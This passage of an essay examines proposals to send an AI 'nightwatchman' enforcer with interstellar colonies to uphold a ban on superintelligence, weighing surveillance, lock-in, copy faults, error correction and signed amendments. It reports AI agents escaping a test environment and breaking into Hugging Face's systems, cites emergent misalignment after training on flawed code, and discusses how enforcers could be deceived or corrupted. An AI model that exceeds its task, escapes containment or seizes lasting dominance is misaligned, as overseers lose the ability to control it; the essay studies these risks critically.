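| Collapse of society or loss of values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |

If the ten harms were independent, the chance that at least one is real and deadly would be 99.6 per cent. Much of that comes from self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, which are deadly to prepared neighbours only if attackers have the advantage, and Stone now thinks defenders do. Without those three, the chance falls to 74 per cent, or to 61 per cent with the 2026 essay's estimate of 25 per cent for vacuum decay. Most of the remainder comes from speculative physics, to which Stone gave a standard 10 per cent (20 for strange matter). Stone has since put the chance that at least one such harm is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent,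 depending on the day.

Finnveden gives the most detailed reply in the discussion of Stone's essay. He notes that the 50 per cent figure for vacuum decay is the probability that decay is possible in principle, not that anyone could cause it. Stone answers that advanced enough technology can do anything physics permits, but Finnveden's black hole example is a counterexample to this. Finnveden also thinks that an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile probes and destroy them, and that a collapse of society in one place, unlike the other harms, would not spread everywhere. He remains especially concerned about vacuum decay.

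Another commenter, Sharmake, argues that a civilisation with a swarm of collectors around even one star would be almost impossible to destroy unless current physics is badly wrong. On this view, Stone has identified a small risk that deserves attention but has not shown that settlement will probably end in disaster. Stone replies that each item may be unlikely but that people have barely begun to look, and guesses that the list contains fewer than half of the dangers. Nobody can test that guess. A regime cannot ban machines that nobody has imagined, but it could restrict the superintelligence most likely to invent them.

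The risk could also fall towards zero if distant societies came to agree about such dangers, or if somebody in each colony enforced the rules. Buck, a commenter, expects people to solve the problem by sending AI monitors with the settlers. A reader of the copy on LessWrong thinks superintelligence will almost certainly come before interstellar settlement and will control whatever people settle. Stone answers that the first ship might leave before anyone has built a superintelligence, and that its passengers might not welcome a faster ship that arrived later to govern them.

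## Sending an AI enforcer with every colony

If no outside force can reach a colony in time to stop a forbidden AI system, only a force already there can do it. Earth could send human inspectors with the first ship, but they would die, and their grandchildren would be colonists like everybody else. Several writers therefore propose sending a resident enforcer, an AI system that operates in the colony and enforces a short list of shared rules. It would not have to wait for signals or ships to cross light-years, so it could respond as soon as it noticed a breach and decided what to do. Nobody has built such a system, and every claim about how well it would work is conjecture.

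### Stone's six requirements

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone lists what a system of government would need in order to prevent any colony from destroying all the others:

1. It spreads through space ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
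4. It can observe any activity connected with those routes.
5. It has the power to stop anybody who takes one.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations, and join or work with them so that the other conditions continue to hold.

Stone says that items 3 to 5 basically describe God, and concludes that people might have to create a superintelligence before they settle other stars. Stone also admits that the system has "very authoritarian vibes" and hopes that a long period of reflection before settlement would reveal a freer alternative. Perhaps people could become so wise that none of their descendants would ever cause such a catastrophe.

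Enforcing AI restraint alone is less demanding. Nobody could meet the third requirement today, because it covers dangers from undiscovered physics. But an enforcer that only has to stop forbidden AI needs to know how people build AI, which for now takes chips, electricity and data. The second and fifth requirements are just as hard for this narrower job.

### What Forethought proposes

Forethought worked the idea out in August 2026. It calls the enforcer a nightwatchman, after the "nightwatchman state" of the American philosopher Robert Nozick, which protects people against violence and theft, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The idea had appeared in passing in a supplement to *AI 2040*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends. In outline, the scheme works like this:

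- Every probe that leaves the solar system carries an enforcer, which is itself a superintelligence.
- The enforcer keeps a lasting superiority over everybody else in the colony. To do so, it may have to watch the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligent systems, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.
- It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself on board.
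- It prevents whatever the shared code prohibits, and probably needs the power to audit how people use computers and other resources.
- It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition after a vote or a warning about a newly discovered danger.
- It could switch itself off after people have settled every star system within reach, ideally once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another.

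Forethought adds two optional duties for the enforcer. It could guarantee contracts between people at different stars, so that someone on Earth would know whether a partner in Andromeda was keeping their side of a bargain. It might also collect taxes for public goods such as research or defence against aliens.

The code has three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. The property rule is partly meant to prevent a race for space, in which everyone uses up resources to launch more and faster probes than their rivals. Forethought is unsure how much such a race would waste.

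The three rules do not include AI restraint. The enforcer would restrict other superintelligences to protect its own position, but it would tolerate one that shared its aims. A designer who wanted Earth's limits on AI to hold in the colony would have to add them as a fourth rule. An agreement that bans superintelligence also bans the enforcer, so the parties would have to lift the ban or write an exception before the first ship could leave carrying an enforcer.

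In a footnote, Forethought concedes that some probes would not need an enforcer, because they are very slow or cannot copy themselves. But nobody knows at what point a probe becomes dangerous enough to need one, and an enforcer that arrives after the settlers might find a colony able to outrun or overpower it. For AI restraint, the exemption for slow probes should not apply to ships carrying people. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light might count as slow, but its passengers' descendants could still build a chip factory.

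The switch-off would come in something like 100 billion years, when cosmologists expect the expansion of the universe to have carried other groups of galaxies out of contact. For the first few colonies, the enforcer would be in effect permanent. Gravity will keep the stars of each group within reach of one another, so a disaster after the switch-off could still destroy a whole group of galaxies, though it could not spread to the next. Forethought argues that most lives may be lived after the switch-off, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. It admits that nothing would then prevent vast suffering inside a galaxy.

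### One breach from start to finish

Suppose that, 150 years after landing, a colony at Proxima Centauri has 200,000 people and a chip factory but too few doctors. A group of engineers decides to train a medical AI far more capable than the agreement allows, and over a year they divert 2,000 chips to an abandoned mine.

The enforcer compares the number of chips the factory has made with the number that people have installed or scrapped, and finds that 2,000 are missing. It also finds that a mine that closed years ago is drawing about 2.5 megawatts, roughly what 2,000 advanced chips and their supporting equipment need. It asks the mine's owners for an explanation, gets a poor one and inspects the site. It then refuses to renew the chips' licences, seals the machines and publishes what it found. If the engineers had disabled the licensing mechanism, the enforcer could have cut off the electricity,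 and it would have used force only if that had failed too.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by somebody who works on AI alignment, proposes a similar enforcer on Earth that would act in the same order. If a country prepared an invasion, the AI would first warn it that the attack would fail. If the country went ahead, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anybody.

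The limits of the enforcer's job matter as much as its powers. For AI restraint, they might look like this:

| | Scope |
|---|---|
| Must see | Output of chip factories, the location of advanced chips, electricity use at large sites, what large clusters compute, construction of ships |
| May do | Ask questions, inspect, refuse licences, seal or disable machines, hold back ships, and use the least force that works |
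| Must leave alone | Elections, courts, beliefs, private conversations, ordinary crime, permitted computing, and campaigns to change the code |

Under these limits the enforcer does not punish the engineers, whom the colony's own courts can try or acquit. It may still have made a mistake, and an appeal to Earth would take eight and a half years, so it should prefer steps that people can reverse. If it seals harmless machines, the colony loses their use until the answer arrives, but nobody could undo the release of a hostile superintelligence. The same reasoning could lead the enforcer to seal every computer it had doubts about, so the code would also need a cap on how much it may halt without a local court's consent.

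How closely the enforcer must watch people depends on the smallest cluster that could be dangerous. Forethought mentions Bostrom's idea that everyone should wear a camera and microphone, and hopes that an enforcer would need to monitor only large industry. That seems reasonable for vacuum decay, which might require an accelerator millions of kilometres long, but AI would be harder to monitor. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, 16 chips could do the work of 100,000 in less than nine years. A ban on dangerous research would slow this down, but the enforcer would have to maintain it for centuries and might eventually have to look inside ordinary workshops and homes.

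### Rules that outlast their reasons

Lock-in is a state in which a rule or distribution of power becomes practically impossible to change, and Forethought acknowledges that its scheme would be an example. A code that was too broad and too hard to amend could block moral and social progress, while people would evade or rewrite one that was too narrow or too easy to amend. *The most important thing we'll ever do* gives a reason to worry about blocking progress. Almost every society so far has committed serious moral errors, such as slavery, and people today are probably committing others that settlement could copy across space.

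Forethought replies that people should settle on a final code only after careful reflection. It also argues that other schemes would lock in far more, such as filling space with a single kind of blissful computation or letting one very wise AI make every important decision.

The property rule is the most likely to cause regret. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a future in which people can sell the claims to space they receive, so that the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrives becomes permanent ownership of galaxies. People with more energy and matter could live longer in such a future, so somebody with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The essay suggests giving people shares they cannot sell, or allocating space in stages, starting with the first 1,000 light-years.

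An enforcer could also keep a bad bargain in force long after everybody had stopped believing in it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagines that England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving up Canada in return for the Milky Way, and argues that people today should treat such a treaty as illegitimate. One commenter thinks people would have ignored it anyway, as happened with the Treaty of Tordesillas. Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them in that treaty, but they often renegotiated it, and other states paid it almost no attention. Tordesillas faded because nobody could make France or England respect it, which a machine with lasting superiority and an order to protect property rights could have done.

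A designer who cares only about AI restraint can leave property out of the code. Another partial remedy is to give the rules an expiry date. When states founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, they adopted interim arrangements and agreed to negotiate permanent ones later, which they did in 1971. An expiry date would be risky for the ban on forbidden AI, because a war on Earth or a broken transmitter could prevent renewal and end restraint in every colony. It would be safer to let the other rules expire and keep the ban until somebody repealed it.

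### One flaw in every copy

If every colony has the same enforcer, a single bug could make all the enforcers fail while they hold superiority over their colonies. Forethought suggests using several very different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that this raises the chance that at least one of them has a flaw.

Suppose that each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and that flaws in different designs are independent. With a single design, the chance that every enforcer fails is 1 per cent. If the colonies divide ten designs among them, the chance that all ten fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one does is

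1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If a harm stays local, sending ten different enforcer designs is clearly better than sending one, because a flaw in one design would affect only a tenth of the colonies. A single design is safer if the harm is one that no colony could defend against, because any one flawed design among the ten could destroy everybody. Earth therefore has to know which harms are possible before it can choose how many designs to send.

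Putting several designs in the same colony avoids part of this dilemma. If three enforcers had to decide by majority, a wrong decision would require two of them to be flawed, and the chance of that is about 0.03 per cent. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a similar arrangement, in which one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the limits and a third carries it out.

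All of this depends on the flaws being independent, and experience with ordinary software suggests they may not be. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. AI systems trained on similar text with similar methods could easily have more in common than those programmers did.

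### Surveillance and self-rule

Forethought expects the surveillance to be fairly extensive. The enforcer has to notice attempts to build superweapons, launch ships or disable it, and may have to monitor every large industrial facility at the star. Forethought would limit this by keeping the enforcer's purpose narrow and adjusting its effort to the danger. A few people who avoid their galactic taxes do little harm, so the enforcer can be lax about them, but it has to be strict about vacuum decay.

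Promises of this kind did not reassure some readers of the proposal for Earth. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* argued that a body with a monopoly on violence, control over AI and access to space, and enough surveillance to prevent its own overthrow comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. The commenter would feel better about a future that emphasised freedom and defensive technology, but was open to several enforcers with separate territories, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Between stars, moving from one territory to another would take decades. Separate territories would also defeat the purpose of AI restraint, since the laxest one would set the level of risk for everyone.

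Another commenter argues that AI inspectors could protect privacy better than human ones, because people can wipe an AI's memory after it searches a laboratory and keep only its report on weapons. A human inspector cannot forget the love letters on the desk. A third replies that nobody should believe a promise to search only for weapons, because even if it is true at first, those in power will be tempted to use the searches for something else.

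Forethought accepts that its scheme may be incompatible with some ideas of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends one such idea, that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. By this standard, a colony that never felt the enforcer's power might still be unfree, because it could never get rid of the enforcer. Supporters could answer that an enforcer bound to a short public code cannot interfere at will, and so resembles a constitution more than a master, which is a good answer if the code's limits hold.

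### Who writes the code

Forethought does not settle who should draft the code or vote on changes to it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* says the major powers would negotiate it, and cites as grounds for optimism that the American states agreed on a constitution despite their quarrel over the slave trade. The example is unfortunate, because the states' compromise prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and a separate article ruled out even a constitutional amendment on this point until then. A code negotiated by great powers would likewise contain whatever they insisted on, and the proposal considers an exception that would let China invade Taiwan.

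The proposal also shows how a narrow task grows during drafting. Its enforcer keeps the peace and controls rival AI systems, but also prevents "underhanded negotiation tactics". One commenter objects that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, and doubts that any major state would give up invasion as a last resort.

Settlers would have little say in the code, since most of the people who live under it will be born long after it is negotiated. There may also be few negotiators. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon becomes worthless and those who can spend the most on computing gain the greatest cognitive ability.

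Later votes would be slow and open to manipulation. If the farthest colony were 1,000 light-years from Earth, collecting its votes and sending back the result would take at least 2,000 years, and the voters would be dead by then unless people lived far longer than they do now. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* worries that people could claim more than their share of space by cloning themselves, which would also give them extra votes.

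### The condition that Forethought sets

Forethought would not trust any present government with an enforcer's powers, since surveillance that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely defined tasks. It also points to research on structured transparency, which limits access to information so that an inspector learns the answer to one question and nothing else. Forethought "would probably oppose" its own scheme if there turned out to be no way to get strong guarantees that the enforcer would apply only the narrow code.

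The guarantees would have to be extremely strong. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", and a Forethought footnote explains this as an expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, far below one. Let N be the number of colonies, t the number of centuries, a the number of serious attempts at a breach per colony per century, and f the chance that the enforcer fails to stop an attempt. Then

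expected failures = N × t × a × f

A modest case of 1,000 colonies over 10,000 years, with one attempt per colony per century, involves 100,000 attempts. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, the failure rate per attempt, f, must be one in ten million. Being 95 per cent confident of this would take about 3/f trials without a failure, or 30 million. Every trial would also have to resemble a real attempt by people who had lived with the enforcer for generations and knew how it behaved. Testing alone cannot provide this, which is why Forethought hopes for proof.

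Engineers can prove that some ordinary software does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009 a team in Australia announced such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. A large AI model consists of billions or more numbers that no person wrote, and developers have no specification to check them against, since nobody has written a mathematical definition of "forbidden AI system" or "legitimate authority". Proofs are more realistic for the equipment around the enforcer, such as the licensing mechanism in the chips or the switch that limits what it can control.

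### Using superintelligence to enforce a ban on it

In 2026, developers can offer evidence from tests and monitoring, but it falls far short of a guarantee. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on narrow cybersecurity tasks went beyond those tasks, escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Training an AI for a single role can shape its values more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* concludes from this result that an AI trained as a nightwatchman would pick up other values, and that states could not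 trust it to be neutral.

The scheme is therefore circular. People want AI restraint because nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, but the scheme needs a safe superintelligence to enforce that restraint. Commenters on the same article ask why anyone who could build one would stop at a nightwatchman. One of them would rather build an AI whose goal is to make everybody flourish.

The first of two ways out of the circle is to delay expansion. If restraint is a pause, people can use it to learn how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, and launch the first ship only afterwards. Colonies would still need the enforcer, because somebody could always build an untrustworthy superintelligence later. This option doesn't work for anyone who wants a permanent ban, and the wait could be very long.

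The other option is to send a weaker enforcer. It only has to be stronger than what it polices, and the colony has no superintelligence while the ban holds. An AI no more capable than the permitted ones might be enough if it controlled the chip licences and could see into the factories. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone's sequel to the essay with the six requirements, quotes a version of this idea from Jacob Watts, who imagines a distributed system that is not very powerful itself, instantly deletes everything irrelevant that it sees, and alerts others when it finds something dangerous.

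A weak enforcer would lose to a finished superintelligence, so it has to act early. The code would have to prohibit steps that come long before one, such as building large chip factories or keeping uncounted chips. The colony would have a less frightening machine but stricter limits on its industry. Watts's version also needs local people to respond to the alarm, which they would do if a few engineers were cheating but not if the colony's government was.

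### Stone's alternatives

In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone names three features that make a galaxy-wide catastrophe inevitable. The inhabitants of space are powerful enough to cause one, they have different values and act independently, and they live in many places. Removing any one of these features would greatly reduce the danger. Stone expects any plan made today to be very bad and declines to choose a favourite because that could help lock one in.

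**Caps on resources.** If triggering a catastrophe takes a great deal of energy, nobody should own enough to do it. Stone imagines a limit of one star system, or perhaps a million, that only the enforcer may exceed. Colonies might pool resources to get round the limit, so the enforcer would also have to watch their communications and draw borders between them. Stone finds this hard to reconcile with free will, and worries that the enforcer could become corrupt, change its aims or cause a catastrophe itself.

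Limiting each colony to the power of one star might work against vacuum decay, but it would not restrain AI. Even a dim star like Proxima gives off vastly more power than a data centre needs, so the colony could build as many data centres as it liked. A useful cap would have to limit chips, and someone inside the colony would have to count them. A central enforcer would also respond as late as any other outside force.

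Under **mutual enforcement by neighbours**, colonies agree to act together against any of them that exceeds the limit, with no single enforcer. They have good reason to, because each would fear domination by a colony that grew too strong. Stone objects that the arrangement can fail at many points. A few colonies only have to decide that the limit is stupid and combine their resources, and among billions of colonies this would probably happen often.

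Distance makes AI restraint harder to enforce. If attack takes a hundred times as many resources as defence, colonies need the output of ten stars to overcome a violator that uses a tenth of its own star's output for defence. If people had settled every star, at the density found near the Sun, the ten nearest colonies would lie within about 8.4 light-years of the violator. Fleets travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would not all arrive until about 93 years after the breach, and the attack would have taken the ten colonies' entire output.

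**Colonies that all behave alike.** People could keep colonies from diverging by sending the same AI systems to every star and updating them from a central place. Stone notes that if every star system ran the same program, the chance of a catastrophe would be close to either zero or one. Every colony would share any flaw in the program, just as identical enforcers would. The centre would also be a single point of failure.

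**Expansion without independent actors.** People could stay in the solar system and send out machines that collect energy or run computations for them, without founding any society that could break an agreement. Or settlers could live in virtual worlds that machines maintain, unable to affect anything outside them. Stone thinks the second option might still be close to the best possible future if digital minds can be conscious, which some philosophers deny.

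Of the four, this suits AI restraint best, because it leaves nobody at another star who might want to build a forbidden system. But people would lose the chance to found new societies, which for many of them is the point of going. It also does not fully avoid the circularity, because machines that mine planets and repair themselves for thousands of years, far from anybody who could correct them, would need to be quite intelligent. Earth would have to be nearly as sure of them as of an enforcer, although they would have no people to rule over.

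## Keeping distant copies of an institution faithful to its rules

An enforcer that obeys its code when it leaves Earth must still obey it centuries later, after it has replaced all its chips with local ones and sent copies of itself to other stars. Human institutions seldom stay this faithful to their rules, because their members die and are replaced by people who want other things.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), led by Lukas Finnveden with contributions from Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that machines could do better. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and he admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

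### How a goal could outlast its makers

Finnveden assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. He claims that people could then set up institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, though he does not claim that anybody will. One of his examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and a ban on superintelligence would work the same way.

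Governments have fallen because foreign armies invaded, leaders grew old and died, new technology changed what people valued, or soldiers and officials turned against them. AI staff would not age, and if they shared the institution's goal, they would have no reason to rebel. An institution that ran the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

The institution would store its goal as one or more minds, because people cannot get enough answers from a text. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology invented long after their deaths. An AI that had discussed hundreds of borderline cases with the people who drew up the rules would know much more about what they wanted. The institution could keep this AI unchanged in storage and start it up whenever a hard case arose.

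The AI systems that do the daily work have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they want. Finnveden suggests resetting them often to a state that the institution has tested. Copies with less experience would supervise systems that need a lot of it. For important decisions, the institution would start several copies of the original mind and brief each one differently, to see whether the verdict depends on the briefing. If an argument kept corrupting its systems, the institution could refuse to consider that argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

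*AGI and Lock-in* argues confidently that the information would survive and that a dominant institution could defend itself. It expresses less confidence that people can give an AI the right goals, or that those goals would never drift. Finnveden knows of no credible objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every source of drift. He expects giving AI the right goals to be easier here than for AI companies today, since human-level systems would be enough and the institution could forbid careless competitors. The institution would need uncontested military and economic dominance, which it could get if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Even then, hostile aliens, the end of usable resources or a physical event affecting the whole universe could stop it.

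A ban that covers only superintelligence would permit human-level enforcers like these. Enforcers must also be dominant, which is harder to achieve between stars because an enforcer that lost control of its colony could expect no help for decades.

Finnveden also prefers to have one central body interpret a complicated set of rules and answer everyone else's questions about doubtful cases, because separate interpreters might slowly arrive at different readings and come into conflict. But an enforcer at Proxima Centauri could not wait years for Earth's opinion on a suspicious factory, so every colony needs its own interpreter. Finnveden proposes setting, before departure, a procedure for settling differences when colonies later meet.

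If an enforcer is repeatedly reset to the same state, colonists can study it and try one story after another to deceive it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and people make a thousand attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds within a thousand years is 63 per cent. Resetting the enforcer may also be cruel. Finnveden notes that resetting people in this way would be a serious wrong, and that AI systems might have interests too.

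### Three copies and a vote

Error correction means storing information with redundancy, so that a machine can detect damaged copies and repair them. In the simplest version, the enforcer keeps three copies of its code. Suppose that in any year each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a chance p of one in a million of flipping in any one copy. Once a year the enforcer compares the copies bit by bit, accepts the majority's version and rewrites the odd one out. It makes a mistake only if the same bit has flipped in at least two copies:

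P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

The factor of 3 appears because the two damaged copies can be any of three pairs. If the enforcer kept a single copy of a million-bit code, about 20,000 words of plain text, it would pick up roughly one error a year. With three copies and a vote, that falls to one error in about 330,000 years. With five copies, three would have to fail together, and the chance of an error in any one bit falls to about 10⁻¹⁷ a year.

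The yearly repair matters as much as the number of copies, so an archive sealed in a vault still needs a caretaker to compare and correct its copies. If nobody compared the three copies for a million years, each bit would have a 43 per cent chance of being wrong in any one copy, and a majority vote among the three would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

Error-correcting codes take up far less space than three full copies, and *AGI and Lock-in* explains that redundancy can protect calculations too. A computer can do each step several times on different hardware and pass on the most common result. With the error chances above, doing each step five times instead of three is enough to protect a calculation 300,000 times as long.

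All these figures come from multiplying p by itself, which is correct only if errors in different copies are independent. Suppose that one error in a thousand has a common cause, such as a burst of radiation or a bad batch of chips, and damages the same bit in every copy. The chance of a wrong result is then at least 10⁻⁹, more than 300 times the calculated figure, however many copies the enforcer keeps. Finnveden accepts that independence fails for large accidents, such as a meteor hitting a computer, and proposes storing copies far apart. Earth could hold a copy for every colony, but a colony at Proxima would have to wait 8.5 years to retrieve it.

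Colonies could check each other's copies without sending the whole code. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Even a weak laser sending one bit every 20 minutes could transmit the fingerprint in less than four days. A match shows only that the sender has the right file or once had it, because a corrupted enforcer could keep sending the old fingerprint while running a different program.

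### Faithful copies that still fail

Error correction preserves a bad rule as well as a good one. Suppose the code forbids training an AI system with more than 10²⁶ operations, and somebody later finds a way to build a superintelligence with a thousandth of that. Every colony could follow its perfect copy of the rule and still build the machine the rule was meant to prevent. If a sensible local official lowered the limit in one copy, the yearly vote would change it back.

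An enforcer can also misapply the right rule to a new situation. Colonists might connect thousands of human brains with implants, or grow nerve tissue in tanks until it outperforms any chip. A code that mentions only chips and software would not cover either case. Three copies of the same stored mind would probably make the same mistake, so a vote among them would not catch it. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an enforcer of a weapons ban need not decide every borderline case as its makers would have, provided that it stops flagrant breaches and seldom interferes with normal life. However, an enforcer might still treat nerve tissue grown in tanks as a borderline case until it was too late to intervene.

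Voting also assumes that most copies are honest. A violator who gained control of two copies out of three could use the repair procedure to overwrite the third. Deception is harder to handle than damage because a hostile program can send different messages to different partners, while a broken memory chip gives everyone the same wrong bit. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that computers that cannot sign their messages can reach reliable agreement only when fewer than a third of them are deceptive, so a group needs at least four computers to tolerate one deceptive member.

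### Machines that build machines

The enforcer also has to replace its sensors, robots and chips with ones made in the colony, and every ship that carries a copy onwards will need equipment built there too. This makes the enforcer partly a self-replicating machine. Researchers trying to explain why no alien probes seem to have reached the solar system have argued for decades about whether such machines could keep to their original design.

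In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated one might destroy its makers or turn the whole galaxy into copies of itself. They were answering a paper by the physicist Frank Tipler which, according to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), had already proposed building in restrictions so deep that a mutated copy would never start working. Wiley thinks a simple checksum, a number calculated from the blueprint that reveals any change in it, might be enough.

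Wiley also compares probes with living cells. Visiting every star in the galaxy would take about 100 billion copyings, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. He concludes that a galaxy of probes would run about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. About two in five Americans get cancer at some point, so the risk would be around four in a million. The calculation assumes that probes copy themselves as reliably as cells do, which nobody can know. Wiley expects deliberate engineering to do much better than evolution, and he is probably right about the blueprint.

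Checksums don't protect hardware. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes how a line of self-replicating probes could break down even if its software never changed. A similar breakdown can happen in cells, which build proteins with ribosomes. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they help build their own successors. If they are accurate enough, the error rate settles at a steady level. Below a certain accuracy, each generation is worse than the one before until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe.

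A simple formula (not Kowald's own) shows why there is a threshold. Let e be the error in one generation of machines, a the factor by which it carries over to the next, and b the new error that each generation adds:

next e = a × e + b

If each new copy of an institution adds 1 per cent error of its own and inherits half of its parent's error, the total levels off at 2 per cent. If the inherited error instead grows by a tenth with each copying, the total passes 100 per cent in the 26th generation.

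In Kowald's toy model, every copy works 5 per cent less well than its parent, and a probe that falls to a tenth of the original quality can no longer reproduce. This happens after 45 generations, so if stars are 5 light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years from home. They slow down long before that, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

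Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes above the threshold. He thinks they would not bother, because mortal beings want results soon and care little about stars that their probes would reach tens of thousands of years later. This may be true of explorers, but the makers of an enforcer would need the thousandth copy to be as good as the first, so they would have a reason to build more precisely. Careful manufacture takes longer, however, so a violator's probes, built quickly and reliable for only forty generations, could multiply faster than the enforcer's.

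The engineer Alex Ellery thinks precise measurement can stop hardware faults from accumulating. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) recommends calibrating the machinery, protecting the blueprint with error-correcting codes and limiting the number of generations. Calibration works only if the machine compares its work with a standard it did not inherit from its parent. Until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris, and over about a century its official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms. Scientists now define the kilogram by a constant of nature, so a colony with good instruments could recreate it without bringing a reference weight from Earth. Its robots could then correct any fault they measured, but they would miss those that nobody had thought to measure.

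Other faults would still pass from parent to offspring. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes a warning that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Software can pass on faults too. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns readable code into machine instructions) that secretly added a back door to other programs and to every new compiler it produced, without leaving a trace in any program's readable code. An enforcer that inspected only its own blueprint would miss both kinds of fault.

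Ellery's limit on generations is modelled on the Hayflick limit, the roughly 50 divisions after which ordinary human cells stop dividing in the laboratory. Cancer cells usually escape that limit, and a probe with a damaged generation counter could do the same, so the safeguard is least reliable in mutants, where it is most needed. Limiting an enforcer's generations would be dangerous even if the limit worked, because colonies founded after the last permitted generation would have no enforcer unless settlement stopped there too.

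Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve*, list further precautions for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. They would fix the machines' neural networks to prevent learning, cut off communication between machines, and control the supply of scarce metals so that people could stop production. At another star, though, a machine could find its own metals, and it would have to learn in order to recognise a new kind of AI.

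Enforcers also need a way to recognise each other. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) studies probes that mutate and begin to prey on others. It suggests that a probe could accept anything within a certain range of its own design as one of its own kind, so that small mutations do no harm. But small changes add up. If every generation accepts offspring that differ from it by up to 1 per cent, one of the probe's dimensions could grow to 2.7 times its original size in a hundred generations without any parent rejecting its offspring. Enforcers should therefore compare newcomers with the original design rather than with their parents.

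Some engineers doubt that probes could copy themselves at all. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), the writer asks whether anyone has drawn up a full process for turning asteroid material into finished iron parts without supplies from Earth. He also asks how a probe would make electrical insulation and chip packaging without organic materials, and what would survive 10,000 years of travel. The last question hardly applies to a 42-year flight to Proxima, but the others apply to any enforcer that has to last. An enforcer without its own chip factory must rely on spare parts or buy chips from the colonists it polices, who could hide a back door in them.

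### Changing the rules from far away

Rules become outdated, so the enforcer needs a way to receive new ones, and anyone who wants to abolish AI restraint will try to use it. Forethought's nightwatchman would accept both warnings and orders, which carry different risks. A warning can include evidence that the enforcer can check for itself, but every enforcer, including any corrupted one, also learns from it how to cause the catastrophe. An order to change a limit contains no such evidence, so the enforcer has to know who sent it.

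A digital signature can show a distant enforcer that an amendment came from the authority on Earth. The authority signs each amendment with a secret key, and the enforcer checks the signature with a matching public key that it brought along. Nobody without the secret key can forge a signature unless they break the mathematics behind it. Large quantum computers would break the signatures that most of the internet now uses, which is why American standards officials published replacements in 2024. No one can promise that those will last for centuries, so the enforcer should carry several schemes and accept only amendments signed under all of them.

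A thief can steal a key without breaking the cryptography. If seven people in different places each held a key, and an amendment needed four signatures, a thief would have to steal four keys. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and the thefts are unrelated, the chance that at least four are stolen is about 0.02 per cent.

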